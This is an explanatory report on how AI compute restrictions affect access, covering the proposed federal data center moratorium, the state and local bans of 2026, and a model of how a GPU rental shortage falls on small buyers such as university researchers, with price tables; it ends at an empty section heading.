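# How limits on AI computing power affect who can use and study frontier AI

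## The claim that compute limits concentrate access

The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026) would halt construction of artificial intelligence (AI) data centers in the United States until Congress passes laws to protect the public from AI. Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez of New York announced the bill on March 25, 2026. It is one of several proposals to slow or steer AI by limiting compute, the computing capacity that developers need to train and run AI models and that researchers need to study them. Most compute comes from specialized chips in data centers, so a government that controls the buildings or the chips has some control over AI.

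Critics on the left and the right argue that the bill would backfire. Together, their objections amount to a claim that slowing construction would concentrate access to AI instead of slowing its capabilities. Compute would become scarce, the richest companies would buy what there is, and the models would keep improving while fewer people could afford to work with them. Supporters of the bill reply that the construction boom itself is what concentrates power.

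### What the bill would stop, and for how long

A site counts as an AI data center under the bill if companies use it to develop or operate AI models "at scale", a phrase left undefined in the bill. A site also counts, whatever its use, if it can draw more than 20 megawatts and either delivers at least 20 kilowatts to a single rack of servers or cools its hardware with liquid. In Asterisk's *Pausing isn't policy*, Nat Purser of the advocacy group Public Knowledge objects that many ordinary business and cloud data centers also have these features. By Purser's figures, AI made up only about a quarter of data center workloads in 2025.

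From the day of enactment, nobody could begin or continue building or upgrading such a site, though data centers already in service could keep running. The bill also leaves "upgrading" undefined. If it includes replacing old chips with new ones, the freeze would limit the quality of the hardware as well as the number of buildings. The bill has no exemption for universities or public laboratories, so the freeze would also apply to a large liquid-cooled academic supercomputer.

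The pause has no end date. It would last until Congress passed one or more laws that met a long list of conditions and expressly ended the moratorium. Federal officials would have to review and approve AI products before release. Workers would have to share in the economic gains, through policies that prevent job losses and spread the companies' wealth. Data centers built afterwards could not raise consumers' electricity bills, harm the environment or take government subsidies, and they would need a unionized workforce and the local community's approval. None of these conditions covers how buyers would share existing compute during the pause.

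The U.S. Senate bill would also ban exports to any country without comparable laws. The ban would apply to chips, computers and networking equipment for use in AI data centers, or in training or deploying models at scale. Since the United States has not yet passed those laws itself, the ban would probably cover most of the world at first.

The bill looked unlikely to advance in either chamber when its sponsors announced it, according to WRTV's *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez push bill to impose AI data center moratorium* (2026), but it has gained support since. Ocasio-Cortez introduced the House version, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), on June 24 with nine cosponsors, and it went to the Committee on Energy and Commerce. The same day, the committee's top Democrat, Frank Pallone, endorsed a national moratorium, according to Siegel's *Pallone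 calls for national data center moratorium* (2026). Democrats won both chambers in the November midterms, and on November 17 a group of current and incoming House members urged passage, according to the Times Republican's *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium* (2026).

A moratorium has supporters in both parties. Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, wants his colleagues to act on one before they lose their majority, according to Newsweek's *Who are Josh Hawley's allies in national data center moratorium* (2026). The committee's Republican chairman, Brett Guthrie, remains firmly opposed, as Patteson and Merino (2026) reported in *Daily on Energy*. If this Congress does not act, the sponsors will have to reintroduce the bill in January 2027. It would still need either the signature of President Trump, whose administration has pushed for more data centers, or a two-thirds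 vote in both chambers.

### Compute and the ways of limiting it

Developers use compute mainly to train models and to run them. Training sets a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behavior, by running huge amounts of data through it. For the most capable models, training occupies many thousands of chips for weeks or months. Running a finished model takes far less compute for each answer, but the work continues as long as the model is in use and grows with the number of users. Many chips can do either job, so a company that is short of them has to choose between training its next model and serving its current customers.

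Food & Water Watch (2026), an environmental group that campaigns for a moratorium, explains that a company can keep servers in its own data center, rent space for them in someone else's, or use a cloud provider's machines over the internet. Customers usually rent AI chips by the GPU-hour, the use of one chip for one hour. The largest owners of data centers, including Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta, are called hyperscalers.

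Even famous AI developers often rent their computing power. OpenAI and Anthropic, both frontier laboratories (developers of the most capable models), depend entirely on the dominant technology platforms for computing and capital, according to the Institute for Local Self-Reliance's *Introducing "The Data Centers Are Coming"*. A university that rents chips is therefore in the same market as customers that spend billions of dollars. A university that owns its machines can keep using them regardless of rental prices, though the machines age.

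Governments and developers can restrict AI at several points:

- **Construction bans** stop new data centers and leave existing ones running. The federal bill is the largest proposal of this kind, alongside many state and local ones.
- **Export controls** require a government license to sell chips, or sometimes remote use of them, to certain countries or buyers. They mainly change where the chips go.
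- **Caps on training runs** would limit how much computation a developer may put into any one model. They leave the total supply of chips alone.
- **Voluntary pauses** depend on developers agreeing to stop. In March 2023 an open letter asked all AI laboratories to halt the training of systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to step in if they would not.

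No such pause followed the letter. The claim about concentration applies most directly to construction bans and export controls, because these reduce how much computing power some buyers can get. A cap on training might even free chips for other people, unless the laboratories used them to serve customers.

### Using a model and studying one

A programmer who asks a model to write code is using it, while an outside researcher is trying to study it. Outside researchers, who don't work for a frontier laboratory, want to know how the model arrives at its answers, where it fails, and whether its safeguards withstand attacks. Cheap subscriptions can let millions of people use AI without letting any of them examine its internal workings.

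Studying AI can require chips, API access or model weights, depending on the project. A team testing whether a commercial model gives out dangerous instructions may need only API access, which lets it send questions to the developer's servers over the internet and pay by volume. A team that wants to trace a behavior to particular parts of the network needs the weights, which are the model's trained parameters, and chips to run them on. Leading American laboratories keep the weights of their strongest models private, so outsiders mostly do this kind of work on open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. Someone who trains dozens of small models from scratch to see how a trait develops mainly needs chips.

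A shortage of compute would affect these projects unequally. It would directly raise the price of chips, and it could also raise API prices or lead developers to limit each customer's usage. But developers withhold the weights of closed models for commercial and security reasons, so building more data centers would not give researchers access to them.

### Who sees concentration where

DevX, a technology website, puts the argument about access most plainly. If supply stalls while demand surges, prices rise, and big firms can still pay when startups, researchers and schools cannot. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, similarly worries that a lack of infrastructure makes it harder to start a company or forces founders to move to where the data centers are. This is ordinary reasoning about supply and demand, and it gives the direction of the effect but not its size.

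Other critics are concerned about the concentration of wealth rather than access. *Democratic Governance of AI Is the Real Solution*, published in the socialist magazine Jacobin a few weeks after the bill appeared, argues that a moratorium would be a mistake for the left, motivated by a desire to stop wealth from concentrating but likely to make the problem worse. Jacobin also published an opposing article, *Stop the AI Build-Out, Start the Fight* (2026), which argues that a moratorium is the public's only leverage for winning democratic control over AI.

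In *The problem with pausing data centers*, Koopman and Frazier of the Abundance Institute, which opposes the pause, argue that limiting compute "rations progress through politics" and hands the rationing to whoever controls the permits. Their concern is political power, not rich firms outbidding poor ones. They also hold that pausing data centers means pausing AI, and they object to the bill because they think it would work. That view is hard to reconcile with the idea that a freeze would barely slow the leaders.

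Purser doubts that the bill would hold back AI capabilities. It regulates buildings to limit compute, and limits compute to hold back capabilities, and Purser expects too much of the effect to be lost between those steps. Some people who take the risk of an AI catastrophe very seriously share that doubt. They point out that existing data centers would keep running and companies would spend their money on getting more out of the chips they have, so even a full year's freeze might delay the most advanced models by only months. Another worry is that if a pause does hold back the leaders, lagging competitors will have time to catch up, including those that release open-weight models. Access would then spread rather than become more concentrated, which alarms anyone who fears that such models could help people build biological weapons.

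The bill's supporters believe concentration has already happened. In *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, the senator objects to letting "a handful of billionaire Big Tech oligarchs" make decisions that will reshape the economy and democracy. The libertarian magazine Reason disputes the premise in *AI relies on data centers* (2026), arguing that AI companies earn money by selling a service that is worth more to customers than it costs them, so the gains do not go only to the owners.

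The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, gives a fuller account of how the boom concentrates power. Large technology companies spent decades gathering data and money, and now use both to control the main inputs to AI. Mergers tighten their control, as do circular deals in which firms finance their own customers. The institute's *Enact a Federal Moratorium on New Data Centers* backs a temporary national freeze, mainly so that states and towns can pass rules to protect their residents. The institute looks largely to competition law to address concentration itself, for example by barring cloud companies from also selling AI models.

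The security writer Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan E. Sanders (not the senator) also regard concentrated wealth and power as the greatest danger from AI. But in *The Fight Against AI Data Centers Is Important* (2026), they worry that the fight over data centers distracts from that danger. They argue that AI companies can tolerate losing a good share of their proposed sites and would rather debate construction than how their products should be introduced into medicine or law. Schneier and Sanders call opposition to data centers a starting point and want broader remedies, including a tax on AI computation.

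AI Now and the critics disagree less than they seem to. The boom may have enriched a few companies, as AI Now argues, and a freeze could still entrench them, as the critics argue, because a ban on new construction would not take chips away from the firms that already own the most.

### Four links

The claim that a restriction concentrates access instead of slowing AI depends on four premises, any of which could be false even if the other three are true.

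1. **The restriction removes capacity.** This fails if builders go elsewhere, or if a lack of chips or electricity would have held them back anyway. When Singapore paused new data centers between 2019 and 2022, Purser notes, compute in the region kept growing, with large commitments by American companies in Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia. A pause across the whole United States would be harder to get around, and the export ban in the federal bill exists partly to close that route.
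2. **The shortage falls on small buyers.** This fails if universities and startups own their machines, have long contracts at fixed prices, or receive compute through public programs.
3. **Leading laboratories keep advancing.** They can do so if they outbid other users for enough chips, or find ways to get more from the chips they have. If each new model needs several times the compute of the last, they may run out of other people's capacity to buy.
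4. **Outside research suffers.** This fails where researchers can manage with a few older chips, or where closed weights were the real obstacle all along.

If the first link fails, there is no shortage, and the restriction neither concentrates access nor slows anyone down. If only the third fails, the restriction does both. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the leading laboratories use 40 of the world's 100 units of compute. Without a freeze, the total would grow to 200, split equally between the laboratories and everyone else. With a freeze, the total stays at 100, and the laboratories outbid others until they have 60. Everyone else drops from 60 units to 40. The laboratories end up with 60 percent of the total instead of 50 percent, but with 40 percent less compute than they would have had without the freeze. Evidence that small buyers lose out in a shortage is therefore not enough to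 show that the leaders carry on at full speed.

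## How much capacity construction bans remove

A construction ban makes compute scarcer only if chips that would otherwise have been running sit idle or go unbought. For that to happen, the ban must block a permit that a serious project still needs, the developer must have nowhere else to build, and the ban must outlast the other delays that hold up almost every data center. Most of the state and local bans of 2026 fail to meet at least one of these conditions, though a freeze in Texas came closer than the rest.

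The industry measures data centers by the electricity they can draw. One gigawatt, or 1,000 megawatts, is enough to run several hundred thousand AI chips.

### What the state and local bans stop

New York adopted the first statewide moratorium on July 14, 2026. The legislature had passed a bill with a one-year moratorium, but Governor Kathy Hochul chose to act alone, according to Hughes's *Hochul puts one-year pause on large data centers in New York State* (2026). Her executive order applies to data centers of at least 50 megawatts, as Coen reported in *New York Enacting Nation's First Statewide Data Center Moratorium* (2026). It pauses state environmental permits for up to one year while officials write new rules, according to the governor's announcement, WebWire's *First Statewide Moratorium on New Hyperscale Data Centers*. A developer that already holds those permits should therefore be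 able to keep building. The order halted $10 billion of development, according to Bisnow's *N.Y. Governor Signs First Statewide Data Center Moratorium, Halting $10B Of Development* (2026).

Maine nearly became the first state to ban data center construction, but its governor vetoed the bill in April. The veto made almost no difference to the supply of compute. *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* (Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026) puts developers' plans for the whole state at less than 5 megawatts. All three writers work at SemiAnalysis, a research firm that sells forecasts of data center construction.

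Local bans have spread much faster. The newsletter Interconnected was tracking 55 active moratoriums in April and 183 once New York and Texas had both announced pauses. By October there were more than 300, according to Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects*. Some are very strict. According to *Where the compute goes when the moratorium lands (part 1)*, a blog post by the cooling equipment maker Iceotope, Santa Fe County adopted an 18-month moratorium and cut its power limit from 100 megawatts to 1, and La Crosse County in Wisconsin halts anything that draws more than 2 megawatts. Limits that low could apply to a university's computing center as well as a hyperscaler's campus.

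Even a strict ban removes no capacity where nobody was going to build. Knuhtsen and colleagues looked at four Indiana counties with moratoriums and found no data centers and no proposals beyond an early stage.

### The Texas freeze

A ban in Texas could significantly reduce the supply of data center capacity. The state accounts for close to 30 percent of the capacity that SemiAnalysis expects the United States to add in 2028 (Barkin, Ma and Knuhtsen, *The Datacenter Backlash Goes Bipartisan*, 2026). In August, Governor Greg Abbott told the state's utility regulator and its grid operator to audit every data center project waiting for a grid connection before approving any new ones, according to the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke. On September 21, he extended the pause to environmental permits (Cobler, *Texas pauses environmental permit approval for data centers*, 2026).

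The September order also affected developers trying to get around slow grid connections. Many now plan to generate their own electricity on site with gas engines or turbines. SemiAnalysis tracks 75 gigawatts of binding orders for on-site power equipment for AI, about 20 gigawatts of which came in the second quarter of 2026. These gas plants need air permits, so developers that had avoided the wait for a grid connection now depended on an approval that a governor could suspend.

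People disagree about how completely Texas enforced the pause. Two watchdog groups, FracTracker and Public Citizen, identified 35 permitting actions in the weeks after Abbott's order (Baddour, 2026, *Texas Continued Permitting Data Centers After Abbott's Pause, Report Finds*). The state's environmental regulator responded that it was complying (Foxhall, 2026, *Watchdog group criticizes TCEQ for advancing data center permits*). Cleanview, an energy data company that checks the state's air permit database every day, saw no new permits for data center gas plants for almost two months (Thomas, 2026, *Texas Just Started Approving Data Center Permits Again*). Both findings may be right, since a permitting action isn't necessarily the final approval of a power plant.

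The freeze ended after about eight weeks. Abbott lost the election on November 3, and two weeks later regulators had resumed their reviews, according to Foxhall's *Texas officials resume environmental permits for data centers* (2026). Within days they approved 2.9 gigawatts of on-site gas plants. Thomas expects them to approve another 6 to 10 gigawatts before the governor-elect, Gina Hinojosa, takes office on January 19. Hinojosa has promised a longer pause, until the legislature passes stricter rules. A pause that began on January 19 would last a little over four months if it ended with the regular legislative session on May 31, or about seven if Hinojosa waited for new laws to take effect in late summer.

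The prospect of a ban has therefore sped up some approvals, but a data center with a permit can still be far from operating. Texas has permitted gas plants with a combined capacity of 24 gigawatts, but only about 3 gigawatts are operating or under construction.

A second Texas freeze would directly affect some of the richest AI developers. Although they can pay for a better place in many queues, they couldn't buy a permit that the state had stopped issuing. The builder of a campus for OpenAI in Shackelford County is putting up all ten buildings at once, with a permit for less than half the power they need. Anthropic's campus south of Dallas has a permit for about 490 of the 1,600 megawatts that the company signed up for, and Thomas considers it the riskier of the two.

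### Two counts that seem to disagree

By October 2026, developers were planning about 21 gigawatts of data centers in areas with local moratoriums. Maya Barkin of SemiAnalysis reviewed each project and judged that only three, totaling about 2.3 gigawatts, would probably open late, according to Tom's Hardware. That is 11 percent of the planned capacity in those areas, and equal to about 6 percent of the 38 gigawatts that SemiAnalysis expected to come online in 2027.

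The bans often did not cover a project's site or the permit it needed. Barkin and colleagues explain that most of the exposed projects already had some protection from the new rules or would not need the affected approval until after the pause expired. Their estimate of the delayed capacity has been rising, however, from 1.5 gigawatts out of roughly 20 in September.

Opponents blocked or delayed at least 75 data center projects worth about $130 billion in the first quarter of 2026, according to *Q1 2026* by Data Center Watch, a project that tracks local opposition. The total for all of 2025 was $156 billion, according to The Online Citizen's *Data center opposition blocks US$130 billion in projects in record first quarter* (2026).

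Anthropic's Texas campus provides a rough way to convert dollars to gigawatts. Its developer lined up a $15 billion loan for the 1.6-gigawatt site. At that price, $130 billion would pay for about 14 gigawatts, or less if the loan covers only part of the cost. Even half of that would be three times Barkin's figure, so the difference in units does not explain the gap.

The two counts differ partly because they measure different causes. Data Center Watch includes projects that ran into local opposition of any kind, while Barkin's audit covers only formal moratoriums. Opposition can seriously harm a project without a ban, and a count of moratoriums misses that harm. Oracle's planned campus in New Mexico, for example, was going to run on its own gas turbines, supplied by a new pipeline. In March 2026 the state land office refused to let the pipeline cross its land. Days later the state's environment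 department, which had received about 7,155 public comments, ordered a hearing and pushed back its decision on the turbines. Oracle switched to fuel cells in April, but these needed the pipeline too, and in May federal regulators opened a full review of it. Knuhtsen and colleagues moved their forecast for the site's first power from 2027 to 2029.

Many announced projects were also never likely to be built. In April 2026 the Texas grid operator was assessing requests for more than 410 gigawatts, nearly five times the grid's record demand. Knuhtsen and colleagues regard 311 gigawatts of demand there as phantom. They were criticizing a different estimate, based on data from the research firm Sightline Climate, but their argument applies to any tally of announcements. When a county rejects a proposal that has no financing, equipment or grid agreement, almost no compute may be lost, even if the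 project's headline value is billions of dollars. Data Center Watch's public summary also combines blocked and delayed projects in a single total, though a six-month delay reduces capacity far less than a cancellation.

Project-by-project auditing is the better way to estimate how many chips the bans kept out of use, because it estimates when each site would have opened. It still depends on the private judgment of SemiAnalysis, which sells forecasts to investors and technology companies and has publicly tied its reputation to the boom continuing. The audit also leaves out the Texas pause. SemiAnalysis forecasts that Texas will add about 18 gigawatts in 2028, so the pause could have affected several times more capacity than all the local bans combined.

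### Where blocked projects go

Developers who expect to lose a vote often withdraw first, so that opponents elsewhere can't point to a public rejection. They then move to a friendlier county, submit a changed design or look for land that needs fewer approvals. Relocating limits the loss of capacity but favors the biggest builders. Knuhtsen and colleagues describe large operators that keep land in several places so that they can move projects, and that also have local lawyers and long relationships with the utilities. A small developer with one site has none of these advantages.

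Singapore's pause on new data centers from 2019 to 2022, which Purser cites against the federal bill, is the usual example of construction moving across a border. Malaysia has more land and lies across a narrow strait from Singapore, so a data center there can serve many of the same customers.

Singapore's pause on new data centers is weaker evidence of displacement than it looks, because much of the American investment in neighboring countries came later. Microsoft announced $1.7 billion for Indonesia and $2.2 billion for Malaysia in spring 2024, more than two years after Singapore lifted its pause and well into the AI boom. Cheaper land and growing local demand would have drawn some of this money anyway. Singapore's experience shows that a ban in one small place doesn't necessarily hold back a region, but it doesn't show how much of the region's growth was displaced from Singapore.

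Moving projects within the United States is even easier, as long as enough states stay open to data centers, but that is less certain than it was. In October Oregon, which had already closed state land to data centers, froze their air and water-discharge permits until July 1, 2027. Just before the midterms, Barkin and colleagues calculated that the states with a pro-pause candidate for governor had roughly 30 gigawatts of capacity planned for 2028, almost half of the national total. Many of those candidates will have lost, and a pause would not delay every project in a state. But if several large states closed at once, developers would have to compete for the remaining sites and power.

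### Bans compared with other delays

Data centers were opening late well before most of these bans existed. According to Sightline data in Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026), more than a quarter of the 110 projects due to open in 2025 were delayed, while Sightline was tracking only nine cancellations. Its sample probably overrepresents heavily publicized projects, which are delayed more often than most, but a late opening is still poor evidence that a ban caused the delay.

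The table sets the length of the state pauses beside the waiting times that Knuhtsen and colleagues reported in June 2026.

| Source of delay | Length |
|---|---|
| Texas pause on environmental permits | about eight weeks |
| Oregon freeze on air and water-discharge permits | almost nine months |
| New York pause on environmental permits | up to one year |
| Most critical electrical equipment | more than one year |
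| Main equipment lines of several large manufacturers | three to four years |
| Bushings for tap changers, a part of large transformers | three to five years |
| Grid connection in several metropolitan areas | seven to ten years |

These waits can overlap, since a developer can order a transformer while waiting for a permit, so the slowest item sets the opening date. Suppose, with invented dates, that a developer could get its permit in January 2027 but its transformer only in March 2028. A pause that pushed the permit back to June 2027 would not delay the opening if crews could still finish the building by the time the transformer arrived. If the developer already had the transformer, the same pause might delay the opening by five months. Bans therefore delay the best-prepared projects most, provided those projects still need a permit.

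The equipment shortage also favors rich buyers, with or without a ban. Manufacturers ask for a deposit to hold a place in the queue, which shuts out companies with less capital. For on-site power systems, the deposit is commonly 10 to 15 percent of the price. Production is slow to catch up. Hitachi Energy announced a new plant in Virginia in September 2025 and does not expect to open it until 2028.

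SemiAnalysis expects the world to add more than 50 gigawatts of data centers in 2027. *Datacenters 2027* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Patel, 2026) suggests that memory and logic chips, rather than data centers, could become the main limit on computing power in 2027 and 2028. If factories can't make enough chips to fill the data centers that do open, a local ban that delays another one removes little or no computing power.

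### The present shortage and a national ban

Bans explain almost none of the compute shortage in late 2026. Getting from buying land to opening a data center can take more than four years, so work on most of the sites that opened this year began long before the first statewide pause. In the six months to June, as local bans spread, Knuhtsen and colleagues changed their end-of-2026 forecast by only about 1 percent for the capacity that North American hyperscalers build for themselves, and by less than 5 percent for the space that companies rent in other firms' data centers.

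Bans should also have little effect on the capacity added in 2027. About three-quarters of the 33.8 gigawatts due that year in the 20 largest state markets was already under construction by November. Bans could affect 2028 much more, because developers have not yet started building most of the 62.2 gigawatts that Barkin and colleagues expect that year. A long freeze in Texas, or several in other large states, could noticeably reduce that total.

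The federal bill would impose a binding national ban that stops even construction already under way, so an early start or an existing permit would no longer protect a project. If such a ban took effect at the beginning of 2027 and lasted two years, it would block up to about 96 gigawatts of capacity, based on SemiAnalysis's forecasts. The whole world had built roughly 50 gigawatts by the end of 2024.

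Other countries could not replace that capacity quickly. The 20 largest state markets alone account for about two-thirds of the growth that SemiAnalysis expects worldwide in 2027, and a new site abroad would need its own land, permits and power. The construction ban would give foreign builders some help, because when one customer cancels an order for electrical equipment, the manufacturer gives the slot to the next in line. Transformers meant for Texas could end up in Malaysia or the Gulf. But the bill's export ban would make it harder to get chips for those sites.

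If chips become the main constraint, the bill would remove less compute than 96 gigawatts could power, because some of the blocked buildings would have stood partly empty. Companies could also get more computation from the same electricity by putting newer chips in their existing data centers, if the bill's ban on "upgrading" turned out to allow it.

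## Who is outbid when compute is scarce

State and local bans did little to cause the compute shortage of 2026, but it is useful evidence of who would lose out if a larger ban made compute scarce. Small buyers lost out for most of the year. Hourly prices rose, but the bigger obstacle was often that cloud companies had nothing to rent for a few weeks or months, or wanted a commitment of a year or more. In late November, small clusters of chips started getting cheaper, while large, tightly connected ones became more expensive.

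### How a price rise divides a shortage

When supply is fixed, the price rises until buyers want no more than there is. How much each buyer gives up depends on its price elasticity, the percentage by which it cuts its purchases when the price rises by 1 percent. For small changes, the price rise is roughly:

**percentage price rise ≈ percentage cut in supply ÷ average price elasticity**

The average elasticity weights each group of buyers by its share of purchases. A group's loss equals the price rise multiplied by its own elasticity.

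Suppose frontier laboratories buy 40 percent of all compute and have an elasticity of 0.2, so they buy only 2 percent less when the price rises 10 percent. Everyone else buys the other 60 percent and has an elasticity of 1, roughly that of a buyer with a fixed budget, who would buy about 10 percent less after the same price rise. The weighted average elasticity is 0.4 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 1 = 0.68.

If a restriction then removes 10 percent of supply, the price rises by 10 ÷ 0.68, or about 15 percent. The laboratories lose about 3 percent of their compute and everyone else loses about 15 percent. Out of an original 100 units, the laboratories' compute falls from 40 to about 39, and everyone else's falls from 60 to about 51.

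Every input here is an assumption: the size of the cut, the 40 percent share and both elasticities. The elasticity of 1 is the best justified, because many research grants are fixed sums. The laboratories' elasticity is much more of a guess.

How the shortage is divided between the laboratories and everyone else depends on the ratio of their elasticities. Everyone else's elasticity is five times as high, so they lose five times as large a percentage of their compute. If both groups had an elasticity of 0.2, the price would rise by about 50 percent, but each group would lose the same 10 percent. A steep price rise is therefore weak evidence that small buyers are losing compute to large ones.

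If universities and others owned a third of the compute outside the laboratories, the remaining renters would lose about 21 percent in the same example, instead of 15 percent, because they would have to absorb more of the cut.

The simple formula understates the price rise for large cuts in supply. If supply fell by 40 percent and the elasticities stayed the same at every price, the price would rise by about 130 percent. The laboratories would lose 15 percent of their compute and everyone else would lose 57 percent, with the laboratories' share of the total rising from 40 percent to 56 percent.

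Large buyers may not cut back much as rents rise. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) describes the demand behind rising rents as "relatively inelastic (for now)". SemiAnalysis argues that AI tools return five to ten times what they cost, so rents could rise a long way before customers used less. SemiAnalysis helps AI laboratories find chips to rent and arranges some of the deals itself, so it knows the market well but also has a commercial interest in it.

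This willingness to pay appears to have limits. In *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*, Phillips (2026) reports that chip rents rose during 2026 while the price of tokens, the small pieces of text that developers charge by when people use a model, fell sharply. Cheaper open models and a price war between OpenAI and Anthropic pushed token prices down. Ara Kharazian, an economist at the business-spending company Ramp, told Phillips that the companies using AI most were slowing their spending most.

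A laboratory that pays more for chips and charges less for tokens needs investors to cover more of the gap between its costs and its revenue. While they do, it can keep buying nearly as many chips when prices rise. If investors became less patient, the laboratory would have to respond to prices more like other buyers, and the shortage would affect all buyers more evenly.

### Three rental markets

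SemiAnalysis divides GPU rentals into three markets by contract length, and different buyers dominate each one, whereas the simple model has one price for everybody.

Short-term rentals last less than three months. They include on-demand chips, which customers rent by the hour, and spot chips, which cost less because the provider can take them back. Many providers use this market to sell leftover capacity, although a few, such as Runpod and Lambda, specialize in it. A university team that needs chips for one experiment would look to short-term rentals first.

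On-demand providers usually keep the same price for a long time. As demand grows, more of their chips are in use, but they may not raise the price until they are confident they can still rent out all their chips at the higher one. A researcher can therefore find that the price hasn't changed since last month but no chips are available.

Mid-term contracts run from three months to about three years. AI product startups and smaller AI laboratories mostly sign for one to three years. SemiAnalysis considers the one-year price the most sensitive sign of a shortage, because it responds to demand from ordinary companies and to overflow from the largest buyers.

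Long-term contracts last four or five years, and AI laboratories dominate them. A single deal often covers 50 or 100 megawatts, enough for about 24,000 or 48,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. Neoclouds, smaller cloud companies that mainly rent out AI chips, like these deals because one sale replaces dozens of smaller ones. They can also use the contract to get a loan on good terms. Sometimes a hyperscaler signs the contract and passes the compute on to a laboratory, so the lender can rely on the hyperscaler's credit.

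Laboratories also affect the market for shorter contracts. In early 2026 they were signing some contracts of less than four years to supplement their larger deals. They were also renewing contracts for older chips, the H100 and H200, which would otherwise have become available to smaller customers. Such a renewal can leave a small buyer with nothing to rent, even though the laboratory never bid against that buyer.

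### The shortage in spring 2026

The midpoint price of an H100 on a one-year contract rose 38 percent, from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, according to the survey price history published with SemiAnalysis's *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*. The middle half of the survey prices ran from $1.45 to $1.95 in October and from $2.00 to $2.70 in March.

On-demand H100s cost between $2.20 and $3.00 an hour in January. They sold out in February and were still sold out in April. Customers who already had on-demand chips kept them even after providers raised prices, because they doubted they could get them back.

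Small orders were hard to fill for almost any rental period. When SemiAnalysis looked for 64 H100s or H200s, half the providers it asked had none left. Some of the largest neoclouds had stopped selling single servers, which typically hold eight chips. Customers had already booked all the capacity due to open before August or September. Some renters were dividing up their clusters and subletting the parts.

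In September, *ClusterMAX 3.0* (Nanos, Harshe and Kruse, 2026), a review of 77 cloud providers, reported that the supply of compute had "gone to zero". It found that the neocloud Nebius could consistently charge more than its competitors and was serving a whole class of newer, investor-funded AI laboratories "at seller's prices".

The largest developers were better placed than universities, but they also had less compute than they wanted. The technology investor Tunguz (2026) quotes Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, as saying that the company was making "very tough trades" and not pursuing some projects because it lacked compute.

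### Eight chips for ninety days

A modest research project might need eight H100s running continuously for 90 days, or 8 × 24 × 90 = 17,280 GPU-hours. The table compares the cost at the two one-year contract prices with the cost if the provider insists on a full year.

| Rental of eight H100s | GPU-hours paid for | Price per GPU-hour | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 days at the October 2025 price | 17,280 | $1.70 | $29,376 |
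| 90 days at the March 2026 price | 17,280 | $2.35 | $40,608 |
| One-year minimum at the October 2025 price | 70,080 | $1.70 | $119,136 |
| One-year minimum at the March 2026 price | 70,080 | $2.35 | $164,688 |

The price rise adds about $11,000 to the project, and the one-year minimum adds another $124,000. Even at the old price, a year's rental would cost almost three times as much as 90 days at the new price.

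The 90-day totals are a little too low because they apply a one-year rate to a short rental. At October's on-demand prices, the project would have cost between about $38,000 and $52,000. By February the team would have found no on-demand H100s, so it would realistically have needed a longer contract, if a provider would sell one that small.

Paying in advance makes the obstacle larger. SemiAnalysis's contract prices assume that the customer pays 25 percent up front. For eight chips over a year at the March price, that deposit is $41,172, slightly more than the whole 90-day project would have cost.

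The elasticity model leaves out this effect because, in the model, a buyer can always buy a little less. If the price rises from $1.70 to $2.35 per GPU-hour, a team with a fixed grant of $29,376 can still afford 12,500 GPU-hours, 28 percent fewer than before, and could run a shorter experiment or use fewer chips. But if the only offer is a one-year contract for $164,688, the team cannot afford any compute.

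Minimum contracts were getting longer in the spring. CoreWeave, one of the largest neoclouds, raised its prices by 20 percent and its minimum contract from one year to three, according to Tunguz. Renting eight H100s for three years at the March rate would cost about $494,000. CoreWeave probably lost few of its main customers, the laboratories, because they were already signing contracts for more than three years.

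A very large customer can sometimes avoid a long commitment. Anthropic rents chips from Elon Musk's SpaceX, which now runs large AI data centers, and is due to pay $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX has delivered all the capacity. After early 2027, the agreement allows cancellation on 90 days' notice, according to 凤凰网's *马斯克再谈SpaceX算力对外租赁，嘲讽对手是“伪超大规模厂商”* (2026). This deal is unusual, and most laboratories' large contracts commit them for years. But those laboratories expect to use the chips for that long, while the research team needs them for three months.

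University groups could get around a minimum term by sharing a one-year contract and taking turns, or by subletting the months they don't need. Both options require someone to sign for the full amount and manage the arrangement, which is easier for a large department than for an independent researcher. Donated or subsidized compute can remove the problem, but only for the projects that receive it.

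Cheaper chips are another option. *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* (Sarı, 2026) gives a median posted price of $1.94 an hour in early November for an on-demand A100, the generation before the H100. Spot chips from the group that includes the A100 and H100 cost about 46 percent less than on-demand chips from the same provider. A team can use spot chips safely if it saves its work often enough to restart after an interruption.

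### Prices by chip in the autumn

Prices rose again in the autumn, led by the newest chips. Nvidia's B200 and B300 are from its Blackwell generation, while the H100 and H200 are from the older Hopper generation. B200 rents rose 48 percent between late August and late November, despite a fall in the last two weeks. The figure comes from Ornn, a company that tracks completed rentals, and was reported in *SpaceX被曝下调Blackwell GPU租金最高约35% 并低价转租Anthropic退还的H200芯片* (SpaceX资讯, 2026).

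The H100's rental price rose much less. One index of completed rentals from neoclouds was $2.74 an hour on October 16, up 4.6 percent from 30 days before, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). Researchers who could manage with older chips therefore avoided most of the autumn increase.

The B300's rental price peaked in mid-October, and the B200's and H200's peaked in the second week of November. The table compares Ornn's figures for completed rentals with Sarı's figures for posted prices. The peak prices are approximate, calculated from the later prices and the percentage falls.

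| Chip | Median posted on-demand price, early November | Completed rentals at the autumn peak | Completed rentals, late November | Fall from peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H200 | $4.61 | $7.77 | $6.53 | 16% |
| B200 | $7.99 | $9.95 | $9.07 | 8.8% |
| B300 | $9.32 | $14.30 | $10.87 | 24% |

### Why the price indices disagree

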